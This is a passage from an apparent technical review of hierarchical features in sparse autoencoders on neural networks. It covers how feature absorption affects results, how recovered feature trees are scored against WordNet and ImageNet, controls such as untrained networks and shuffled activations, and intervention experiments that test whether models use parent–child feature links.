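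Training on the links did more to repair the dictionary itself. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues inferred links from a fully trained SAE and made a single update that moved the overlapping parts of child features' directions to their parents. The SAE's absorption score fell from 42% to 28%, while reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed.

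## Checks against WordNet, human taxonomies and untrained networks

The comparisons so far evaluated links using image similarity, prediction or a language model's assessment. A hand-made taxonomy such as WordNet provides reference links that do not depend on the SAE. To use it, researchers have to match latents to its categories and then score the links between those latents.

### Matching latents to categories

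Take a small taxonomy in which "animal" has the children "dog" and "cat", and "dog" has the children "poodle" and "beagle". Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, match each latent to a category by listing the classes that activate it and finding their lowest common hypernym, the narrowest category that contains them all. They then calculate

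category coverage = classes that activate the latent ÷ all classes in the category,

and the height, which is the average number of steps from those classes up to the category. A latent that fires on poodles and beagles matches "dog", with a category coverage of 100% and a height of 1. One that fires on poodles and cats matches "animal", with a category coverage of two thirds and a height of 1.5.

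Absorption can match a latent to the wrong concept before scoring begins. If the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs, it fires only on cats in this taxonomy, so it matches "cat" instead of "animal".

Peng and colleagues instead start with the categories. For each one, they choose the latent and activation threshold that detect it with the highest F1 score on one set of labeled examples, then measure F1 on another set. Absorption affects this method less, because an animal latent with gaps may still be the best detector of animals. But the same latent can match two categories, such as "dog" and "poodle".

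Words with several meanings cause errors under either method. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, matched the 100 classes of an image dataset to WordNet by taking up to three senses of each name. For 13 classes this brought in wrong senses, such as sealing wax for "seal" and a sweater for "turtle". A correct link between latents can therefore count as an error when a class is matched to the wrong sense.

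### Scoring the links

Suppose an SAE has a latent for each of the five categories, and the recovered tree is correct except that it places "poodle" directly under "animal". Edge precision is the share of recovered links that appear in the taxonomy, and edge recall is the share of the taxonomy's links that appear in the recovered tree. Both are 3/4, because the link from "animal" to "poodle" counts as an error.

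Ancestor agreement compares all pairs of a category and anything above it, at any distance. The taxonomy has six such pairs. The recovered tree has five, all correct, including the grandparent link that is an error under the other score. It lacks only the pair of "dog" and "poodle", so its ancestor precision is 100% and its ancestor recall is 83%.

For a third score, we count the steps between each pair of categories in each tree, then correlate the two lists of distances. The table compares the grandparent error with that of two other trees.

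| | "Poodle" under "animal" | "Poodle" under "cat" | Everything under "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge precision | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Edge recall | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Ancestor precision | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Ancestor recall | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Correlation of tree distances | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Skipping a level, such as placing "poodle" directly under "animal", lowers an edge score as much as a false link, such as placing "poodle" under "cat". Ancestor precision penalizes only the false link. But a tree that puts every node directly under the root also gets a perfect score, so ancestor precision needs to be read alongside recall.

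The choice between scoring direct links and scoring all ancestor pairs matters a great deal for WordNet, which has many levels. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) reports 75,850 direct links among WordNet's nouns and 663,508 ancestor pairs, so only about one pair in nine is a direct link. No ordinary SAE will have a latent for every level. If a dictionary has no dog latent, "animal" is the correct parent for "poodle". A fair scoring method would remove "dog" from the taxonomy and reconnect its children before counting errors. It should also report how many categories were removed, since a dictionary that matches only three categories could score perfectly on those three.

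Correlations of tree distances also need a special significance test. The ten distances in the example come from only five categories, so they are not independent observations. A Mantel test shuffles the category names in one of the trees many times and checks how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

Grandien and colleagues measured a related correlation without a human taxonomy, between the depth of two latents' lowest common ancestor and the similarity of the images that activate them. On CLIP, the correlation was highest for the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, at 0.25, followed by 0.22 for the one with nested sizes, 0.19 for the flat TopK SAE and 0.08 for the expert SAE. Most of these graphs have only two levels, so the score mainly reflects whether similar latents share a parent.

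### ImageNet's categories in vision models

Olson and colleagues applied their method to DINOv2. For each of the model's 40 layers, they trained one L1 SAE with 12,288 latents on the activations of the class token, which summarizes the whole image. The images came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are WordNet categories.

At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven kinds of bird, 12% of the classes in its category. Ninety latents at layer 36 covered every class in a category with more than one class. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The results show that later layers agree better with the taxonomy, and Olson and colleagues found almost no information in the class token of early layers, but their discussion says that early layers agree better.

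Chance is unlikely to explain the 90 latents. At most 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of classes can form a complete category of two. If every latent fired on two random classes, only about 12 would cover a whole category, and larger categories would be even less likely to be covered by chance. Visual similarity is a better alternative explanation. Gray whales and orcas look alike and appear in similar scenes, so a latent for "large dark shape in water" would get a perfect score for "whale".

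The 90 latents are also less than 1% of the dictionary, although the score probably misses some good ones. For example, if a latent that fires on all 59 of ImageNet's bird classes also fires on airliners, its lowest common hypernym becomes a category that includes most of ImageNet, and its category coverage falls from 100% to about 6%.

Olson and colleagues scored latents one at a time, so they did not test whether the whale latent was active whenever an orca latent was, or whether any search would link the two. Their result suggests that DINOv2's later layers contain some of the general categories a hierarchy would need.

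Grandien and colleagues checked their scores on links from the ImageNet hierarchy, not on links between an SAE's latents. They took up to 1,000 images per class and treated class membership as the activation of an ideal latent. Children were more specific than their parents in 94% of links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. The check supports their scores for specificity and sibling similarity, since a real taxonomy does well on both. It also gives a useful ceiling for specificity, because even correct links fail that score 6% of the time.

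### Later tests on language

Peng and colleagues tested their SAEs, trained on text embeddings, against three known hierarchies: word prefixes, cities within larger regions, and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 score was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The larger dictionaries were also more likely to contain good detectors for both a parent and its child. This fits their earlier finding that a lost parent can return in a larger dictionary, but it doesn't test the links between parents and children.

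Peng and colleagues extracted links separately, by searching for correlated activations in the largest Gemini dictionary, and found 114,762 parent–child pairs. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, which fits a taxonomy. Another runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Because Coltrane is not a kind of jazz, that last link would count as an error in a check against WordNet, even if it accurately reflects how the embedding model organizes music. They did not score the full set of pairs against a taxonomy.

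Zhang and colleagues used WordNet to test their theory's prediction that a dictionary should favor a family's shared direction less when the children differ more. For each family of related nouns, they used Pythia 160M's activations to estimate a direction for the parent and one for each child. They then measured how closely the SAE's decoder directions matched each of these. To gauge how much the SAE favored the shared direction, they subtracted the children's average match from the parent's.

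Their preregistered measure, which used the share of a family's examples with the same strongest latent, failed. The theory predicted a negative correlation, but the measure gave +0.41, mostly explained by family size. They then developed the decoder measure on 50 families and tested it unchanged on new ones. After correcting for family size, the correlations on the new families were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. None of 500 regroupings with children from other families matched either result.

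The second test is fairly good evidence that real WordNet families differ from arbitrary groups of words in this dictionary. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because a family with more similar members is likely to have a clearer shared direction under almost any theory. Zhang and colleagues note that their random groups did not match the real ones in word frequency, depth in WordNet or spelling similarity. The measure also does not require the SAE to have a separate parent latent that is active with its children.

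### Why agreement is ambiguous

Training data already contains human categories. People write "dogs and other animals" and caption photographs with category names, and ImageNet's classes come from WordNet. A network that learned these categories would agree with WordNet, but so would an SAE that captured only which words occur together. The same ambiguity applies to the vectors that Park and colleagues built from WordNet categories, since Nava and Wyart reproduced much of the vectors' geometry from word co-occurrence.

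DINOv2 is a better test case because it was trained without captions or labels, so any agreement between its features and a human taxonomy can't come from training on language. But people chose the ImageNet images to represent a list of nouns, and people group animals partly by appearance. To distinguish a learned category from visual resemblance, we would need categories whose members look different from one another.

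Disagreement with WordNet can be more useful than agreement for working out where a link came from. In the "pool" group from CLIP, the link to billiards would count as an error under WordNet, since a billiard game is not a body of water. Grandien and colleagues attribute the group to CLIP's language supervision, because its members share a word but look different.

The link between swimming pools and billiards is more informative than a correct link between "bird" and "chicken", which captions, appearance and the images' usual contexts could all explain. If captions explain the link between pools and billiards, an SAE of the same design, run on the same photographs but trained on DINOv2, should not group them.

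A taxonomy is therefore a poor target to optimize. Wittenmayer and colleagues argue for recovering links from activations because an imposed taxonomy may not match the relations a model uses. An SAE trained to agree with WordNet would have hidden the "pool" group.

### What each control removes

Agreement with a taxonomy becomes better evidence if the same procedure finds much less of it when part of the system is missing.

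| Control | What it removes | If the tree survives, it may come from |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each latent's activations across inputs | co-activation beyond chance | how often the latents fire |
| Shuffle each coordinate of the network's activations, then train a new SAE | relations between coordinates | the SAE or the search for links |
| Use an untrained network | everything the network learned | the text, the architecture or the SAE |
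| Use the input embeddings | processing of words in context | the learned word vectors |
| Fix part of the SAE at random values | part of what the SAE learned | the network, the text or the remaining parts of the SAE |

To test a built-in hierarchy against chance, researchers have to shuffle the network's activations before training and train the SAE on the shuffled version. Suppose they instead shuffle the activations of a parent latent in a trained Tree SAE, and that latent fires on 20% of inputs. The share of its child's firings that it covers falls from 100% to about 20%, so the link looks far better than chance, even though the gate alone guarantees it.

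Input embeddings are a demanding baseline for language models because training has already shaped them. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives an example with simpler categories. A classifier that used selected SAE latents identified parts of speech with 88% accuracy, compared with 54% when trained on random labels, so the categories were real. But classifiers that used the raw activations did about as well at the embedding layer as at layer 30, so this result is not evidence that 30 layers of processing created the categories.

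A feature tree from a middle layer may repeat relations already present in the model's unembedding vectors. Muchane and colleagues found groups of related words when they trained their expert SAE only on Gemma's unembedding vectors, which contain no information about context. A middle-layer tree is therefore evidence of later processing only if it includes relations missing from those vectors. A tree fully present in the vectors can still be something the network learned, since the vectors are learned weights.

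### Autoencoders on untrained networks

The 2025 study *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* ran the untrained-network control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on three randomized versions: the models before training, models with all weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and models with trained embeddings but random weights elsewhere. In a further control, they kept the trained model but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

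The researchers scored each latent by having a language model describe it, then testing whether the description could be used to identify which marked tokens activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, SAEs on randomized networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones. Only the control with changing token vectors stayed near chance.

This makes sense if many latents just detect words. An untrained network gives "dog" the same random vector every time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and "fires on the word dog" describes that latent very well. Changing the vector at every occurrence removes that regularity.

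Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized models with another measure, how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, but in randomized models it was generally lower and did not grow. This matters for hierarchy because a general animal latent has to respond to different tokens, such as "dog", "cat" and "horse". The study measured single latents, so we can't infer from it how many parent–child links a search would find in an untrained network. Such a network could still produce collocations, since its attention layers mix information from neighboring words even with random weights.

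### A hierarchy measured before training

Only one of these random-baseline studies measured a hierarchy. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of two Pythia models, including one before training began. They linked a broad latent to a narrower one if the broad one was active on most of the tokens that activated the narrow one. The overlap also had to exceed chance, and they adjusted the threshold at each point to keep the expected number of chance links at ten or fewer. A "root" is a broad latent linked to at least ten narrower ones.

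The table adds up their results for three of the four layers they studied in Pythia 160M. It leaves out the last layer, where almost all latents became inactive late in training.

| | Before training | After 1,000 steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2,657 | 2,440 | 2,371 |
| Roots | 161 | 564 | 254 |
| Roots as a share of active latents | 6% | 23% | 11% |

The untrained network had well over half as many roots (broad latents with narrower ones beneath them) as the trained one. The number was highest after less than 1% of training, when the model still predicted text poorly. A large number of roots is therefore not a reliable sign of a mature conceptual hierarchy.

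The study's root counts are a fairer comparison of the trained and untrained networks than the share of active latents connected to a central group of 51 "carriers". That share rose from 2% before training to 64% at the end, which suggests a much larger effect of training. But the 2% is low partly because Stecher and colleagues chose carriers that persisted through at least four of the six later checkpoints, and many of them did not yet exist in the untrained network.

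Most of the links also seem not to be taxonomic. The broadest carrier with a clear meaning responded to words that begin a sentence, such as "If" and "However", and the latents beneath it included some that responded to fragments of lists and past-tense verbs. Stecher and colleagues counted a link as taxonomic if the two latents shared at least four of their eight strongest tokens. Over 95% of links in the trained network failed this test, but it is too strict to give a reliable percentage. For example, an animal latent whose eight strongest tokens name eight different animals would fail as the parent of a "dog" latent.

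The SAEs in this study were also trained on at most 256,000 activations each, compared with about 100 million in the study by Heap and colleagues. This study's results give reason to be cautious about counting links, but they don't show how a well-trained hierarchical SAE would behave on an untrained network.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two trained networks, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, while keeping either the decoder directions or the encoder directions frozen at random starting values. In a less strict version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

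These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts in the model. Korznikov and colleagues did not look for hierarchies in these dictionaries, but if the decoder is frozen, a dendrogram of its directions only groups random vectors, even though the latents can score well on these tests.

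The softer version would be less useful as a control for hierarchy. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so two directions that start out orthogonal could turn toward each other until their cosine reached 0.96, which is more than enough for a child to absorb its parent.

Measures of computation may separate trained from untrained networks better than interpretability scores do. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how strongly each latent at the input of a network component affects each latent at its output. In trained networks, each output latent depended on relatively few input latents. These connections were consistently less sparse in networks with random weights, both for ordinary SAEs and for SAEs trained to make the connections sparse.

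## Interventions that test whether the network uses the hierarchy

A network's activations can contain information that its later layers do not use. Sakata and colleagues found this when they fitted their child-to-parent maps on one subject, such as places, and applied them to another, such as people. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps often still gave the right parent, but edits based on them succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of subjects almost never. Activation coverage, clustering and agreement with WordNet all concern what researchers can read from activations. To test whether the network uses a parent–child link, researchers have to change the parent or child part of an activation and measure which behaviors change.

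### Predictions for "animal" and "dog"

Suppose the activation is u + w for a dog and u + c for a cat, where u is the shared animal part. We need one behavior that depends on being an animal, such as answering that a dog breathes, and one that depends on the species, such as answering that a dog barks rather than meows. We measure the strength of each answer by its logit margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.

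With an SAE, researchers can encode the activation a, change some of the latents from z to z′, and add the difference between the two decoded vectors:

a′ = a + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses this form because it preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Multiplying the activation zᵢ of one latent by α changes a by (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. Setting α to zero therefore subtracts the latent's whole contribution. If the network uses the hierarchy, edits to a dog's activation should have these effects:

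| Edit | Activation afterward | "Breathes" | "Barks", not "meows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the parent part | w | weaker | unchanged |
| Remove the child part | u | unchanged | weaker |
| Replace the dog part with the cat part | u + c | unchanged | reversed |

The main alternative is a network that stores "breathes" separately for every species. In that network, removing w would weaken "breathes" and removing u would not, so the first two edits distinguish it from a network that uses the hierarchy. The swap does not, because cats breathe too, so a network with separate facts about cats would give the same answer. The swap mainly checks whether w and c contain the difference between the species.

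The invented property "daxable" makes the test more precise. If the prompt states that animals are daxable, removing u from "dog" should make the model less likely to predict that dogs are daxable. The removal should matter less when the prompt states directly that dogs are daxable, because the model can then use the dog part.

### Controls

Removing u from the activation for a dog leaves only w, which never normally happens because "animal" is present whenever "dog" is. An activation this unfamiliar might disturb any answer. Researchers should therefore also remove an unrelated latent that is active on the same input, scaled so that both edits have the same length. If this weakens "breathes" as much as removing u did, the effect is not specific to the parent.

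A harder control is a false parent with the same coverage as the true one. Co-activation scores cannot distinguish the veterinary-record latent from the animal latent, but an intervention can, because removing the record direction should change the model's predictions about appointments and vaccines but not its answer to whether dogs breathe.

Researchers can also construct false parents. *ExpertLens* (2025) describes a baseline that assigns "animal" children such as "sock", "shirt", "jeans" and "jacket". These words are related to one another, so the baseline breaks only their link with the parent. Real parents shared significantly more of the model's units with their children than false parents did. The comparison measured overlap without editing any links, but an intervention could use the same false parents.

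Testing a sibling requires a different edit, because the cat latent is inactive on dogs and setting it to zero changes nothing. Researchers can subtract the dog activation's component along the cat latent's decoder direction. If that direction is c, "breathes" should not change. If it is (u + c)/√2, as in a fully split dictionary, the subtraction removes half of u, and "breathes" should weaken.

An edit's effect also depends on its sign and size. Researchers often match latents to known features by absolute cosine similarity, which ignores whether the two point in opposite directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an edit that was meant to turn a feature on but pushed in the opposite direction. A ReLU at the output clipped the result, so the measured effect was exactly zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) recommends using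 small steps to check a predicted effect and larger steps to find where the prediction fails, then removing single latents as a second check. Results should also cover many prompts, because the same edit can have different effects on different inputs and sometimes acts against the intended direction (earlier work cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026).

### How absorption changes the result

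An edit through an SAE can only move the activation along decoder directions, so any error in those directions becomes an error in the test. Even if the network uses the hierarchy exactly as predicted, the effect of an edit depends on which dictionary the SAE learned. The table gives the share of each part that an edit removes from a dog's activation under each dictionary. In the soft case, the parent latent fires at half strength on dogs and the dog latent makes up the difference.

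| | Faithful | Soft absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the parent latent: loss of u | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Removing the parent latent: loss of w | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removing the child latent: loss of u | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Removing the child latent: loss of w | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With full absorption, removing the parent latent has no effect because it is already inactive, while removing the child weakens both answers. A network that stored every fact about dogs separately would give the same result, so the test would wrongly count against the hierarchy. Hedging causes the opposite problem. If a narrow dictionary's animal latent points along u + 0.30w, removing it from the activation for a dog also removes about a third of the dog part.

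One repair is to split the child's direction before editing. *When Trees Are Not Enough* gives a decomposition that Shen and colleagues use in training their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE):

d_c = Σ δₚdₚ + r_c,

where the sum runs over the child's parents, each δₚ is zero or positive, and r_c is the part specific to the child. For an absorbed dog latent, d_c is (u + w)/√2, so δ is 0.71 and r_c is 0.71w. The latent fires at √2 on a dog, so its contribution separates into exactly u and w, and researchers can remove either one. If the parent's own direction is wrong, however, the split will be wrong too.

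The split is especially important for links between separate dictionaries, as in the feature forest and nearly all of AG-SAE's graph. In these cases, the larger dictionary's dog latent may contribute u + w by itself, so removing it would also remove the parent's content, even without absorption within either dictionary.

In gated designs such as expert SAEs and Tree SAEs, setting the parent to zero and recomputing the reconstruction also turns off the child. The edit then removes both u and w, and both answers weaken because of the gate. To test the parent alone, researchers have to keep the child's original activation and subtract only the parent's contribution.

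### Directions from labeled data

Labeled examples provide directions that do not depend on the SAE. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of another. In the animal–dog example, subtracting the non-animal average from the animal average gives u + 0.25w, because a quarter of the animals are dogs. Leaving dogs out of the training examples gives u alone. Subtracting the average for other animals from the average for dogs gives w, because u cancels. The missing u made such a probe useless for scoring a parent by its reconstruction, but this test needs a child-only direction.

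Labels do not guarantee a direction that the network uses. On organisms in Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues compared three ways of estimating parent directions from the same hierarchy:

| Method | Picked the right parent | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 44% | 18% |
| Linear classifier (a support vector machine) | 55% | 28% |
| Linear maps from child to parent | 72% | 57% |

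The maps were estimated from how the parent's representation responds to small changes in the child's, which may be why edits based on them worked better than edits based on averages. With averages alone, the link would have looked much weaker in the same network. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that a link is absent.

Using labels also tests the researchers' hierarchy rather than the SAE's. To test a link between two of the SAE's latents, researchers would have to match both latents to labeled concepts, then check whether edits along the decoder directions have the same effects as edits along the labeled directions. If only the edits along the labeled directions have the effects the hierarchy predicts, the network uses the hierarchy but the dictionary represents it badly.

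### What experiments have tested

Few published interventions involve both a parent and its child. Many edit single latents, or groups of them, as in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025).

| Study | What the researchers edited | Did it test a parent–child link? |
|---|---|---|
| *When Trees Are Not Enough* | one latent for each first letter | no, only single latents |
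| Muchane and colleagues | one top-level latent | no, only a single latent |
| *Sparse Feature Coactivation* | groups of latents that fire together | no, only groups |
| Chanin and colleagues' first-letter study | latents for individual words | partly, whether a child contains its parent |
| Zhang and colleagues | parent and child directions in WordNet families | yes, but the effects were the same |
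| Park and colleagues | parent contrasts in the last layer | yes, from the parent's side, without an SAE |
| Sakata and colleagues | the parent direction on a child's name | yes, which parent the model names, without an SAE |
| *Characterizing the Role of Similarity* | subspaces behind property inheritance | yes, without an SAE |

The AG-SAE experiment has the best controls of the experiments that use an SAE. Shen and colleagues used probes to choose one latent for each of the 26 first letters, then tested these latents on 416 new prompts for Gemma 2 2B. They subtracted the latent's contribution from words that begin with its letter and added its decoder direction, at a typical strength, to words that do not. They measured the model's score for the letter minus its average score for the other 25.

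| | AG-SAE | Flat SAE | Letters on which AG-SAE did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the latent | 3.91 logits | 3.23 logits | 21 of 26 |
| Adding the latent | 4.79 logits | 4.22 logits | 24 of 26 |

For AG-SAE, latents for other letters and random directions, all scaled to the same length, changed the outcome by at most 0.14 logits on average, so the effects were specific to the letter.

Extra training does not explain the improvement. Shen and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint for 40,000 steps, either with the full AG-SAE method or with an ordinary SAE loss. For each of 13 latents, they recorded the smaller of its gains in the two kinds of edit. These averaged +0.87 logits with AG-SAE and about −0.2 with ordinary training.

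The improvement was also concentrated in the leading latent. When the researchers removed only that latent, AG-SAE's effect per active latent was 21% larger than the flat SAE's, but the advantage shrank to 5% when they removed two latents and to below 3% when they removed more. The leading latents of both SAEs were active equally often. We would expect this pattern if training had repaired soft absorption, since moving the parent's content out of its children strengthens the parent latent without making it fire on more words. But the researchers let each latent act at its own natural strength, so AG-SAE's larger effect may just reflect larger edits.

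These experiments do not test AG-SAE's links, because the researchers did not use the graph to choose which latents to edit and did not edit any latent together with its parent or child. To test a link, they could remove a "starts with S" latent from "short" and check whether the model can no longer identify the first letter but still treats the word as the opposite of "tall".

The first-letter absorption study comes closer, because its test on the "short" latent separated the parent's content from the child's and showed that the model used the parent's content. It did not test whether the rest of the latent supported behavior specific to that word.

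Zhang and colleagues compared parents with children in WordNet families at layer 6 of Pythia 160M. Adding a family's parent direction raised the score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523 logits, which increases its odds by about 5%. Subtracting it lowered the score by 0.0474, and random directions had almost no effect. But adding the child direction had the same median effect, 0.0523.

A child direction that contains the parent's should raise the parent's score, so the equal effects do not rule out a hierarchy. Equal effects would also occur if the two directions were nearly identical, or if the child-specific part raised the parent's score by itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the family's shared subspace and not to a particular parent latent. They propose repeating the test after making the parent and child directions orthogonal. The repeat would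 also need to measure a child-level outcome, such as the score for "apple" against "pear", because under a hierarchy the child-specific part should change that outcome but not the parent's score. Removing the parent direction had only about a sixth of the effect of adding it, so there is less evidence that the model relies on it in ordinary text.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction that editing a parent category leaves the contrasts among its children unchanged. Besides the edit from plants to animals, they tested one from fluids to solids. It raised the log-odds of words for solids over words for fluids by 9.8, but changed those of food over crystals by only 0.4. An edit from scientists to contestants changed the log-odds of contestants over scientists by 14.4 and those of athletes over players by −0.15. These differences are large, but like the result for plants and animals, they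 follow from the word vectors alone.

Sakata and colleagues made their parent swaps at every layer, so the swaps could affect later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swaps succeeded on 35% of research topics and 67% of places. One edit made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but another failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. The success rate does not measure whether an edit left other facts about the child unchanged, which the first row of the predictions also requires.

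The evidence from steering and circuits is less direct. Muchane and colleagues report that adding one expert SAE latent, for magazines and news websites, promotes words such as "Forbes", "Bloomberg" and "CNN". Their architecture would make it easy to swap one child for another, but they did not report doing so. *Sparse Feature Coactivation* describes groups of latents for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as a word's first letter, and measures how much removing a group's members changes the model's output. Most relation groups lie in the last quarter to half of the network's layers. This is evidence of where the model processes a relation, but it doesn't show whether one latent in a group is the parent of another.

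The study of property inheritance comes closest to testing a hierarchy in the computational sense, because it measures what the model infers from a category. It uses distributed alignment search, a method that learns a subspace whose contents researchers can swap between prompts to change the model's answer. Even on controlled subsets of the data, those subspaces reflected similarity as well as category membership, so an SAE version would need cases where similarity and category membership don't match. If the network uses a "bird" latent as a parent, removing it should weaken an inherited property for penguins, which are birds but look unlike most birds. Adding it should give that property to bats, which only resemble birds.
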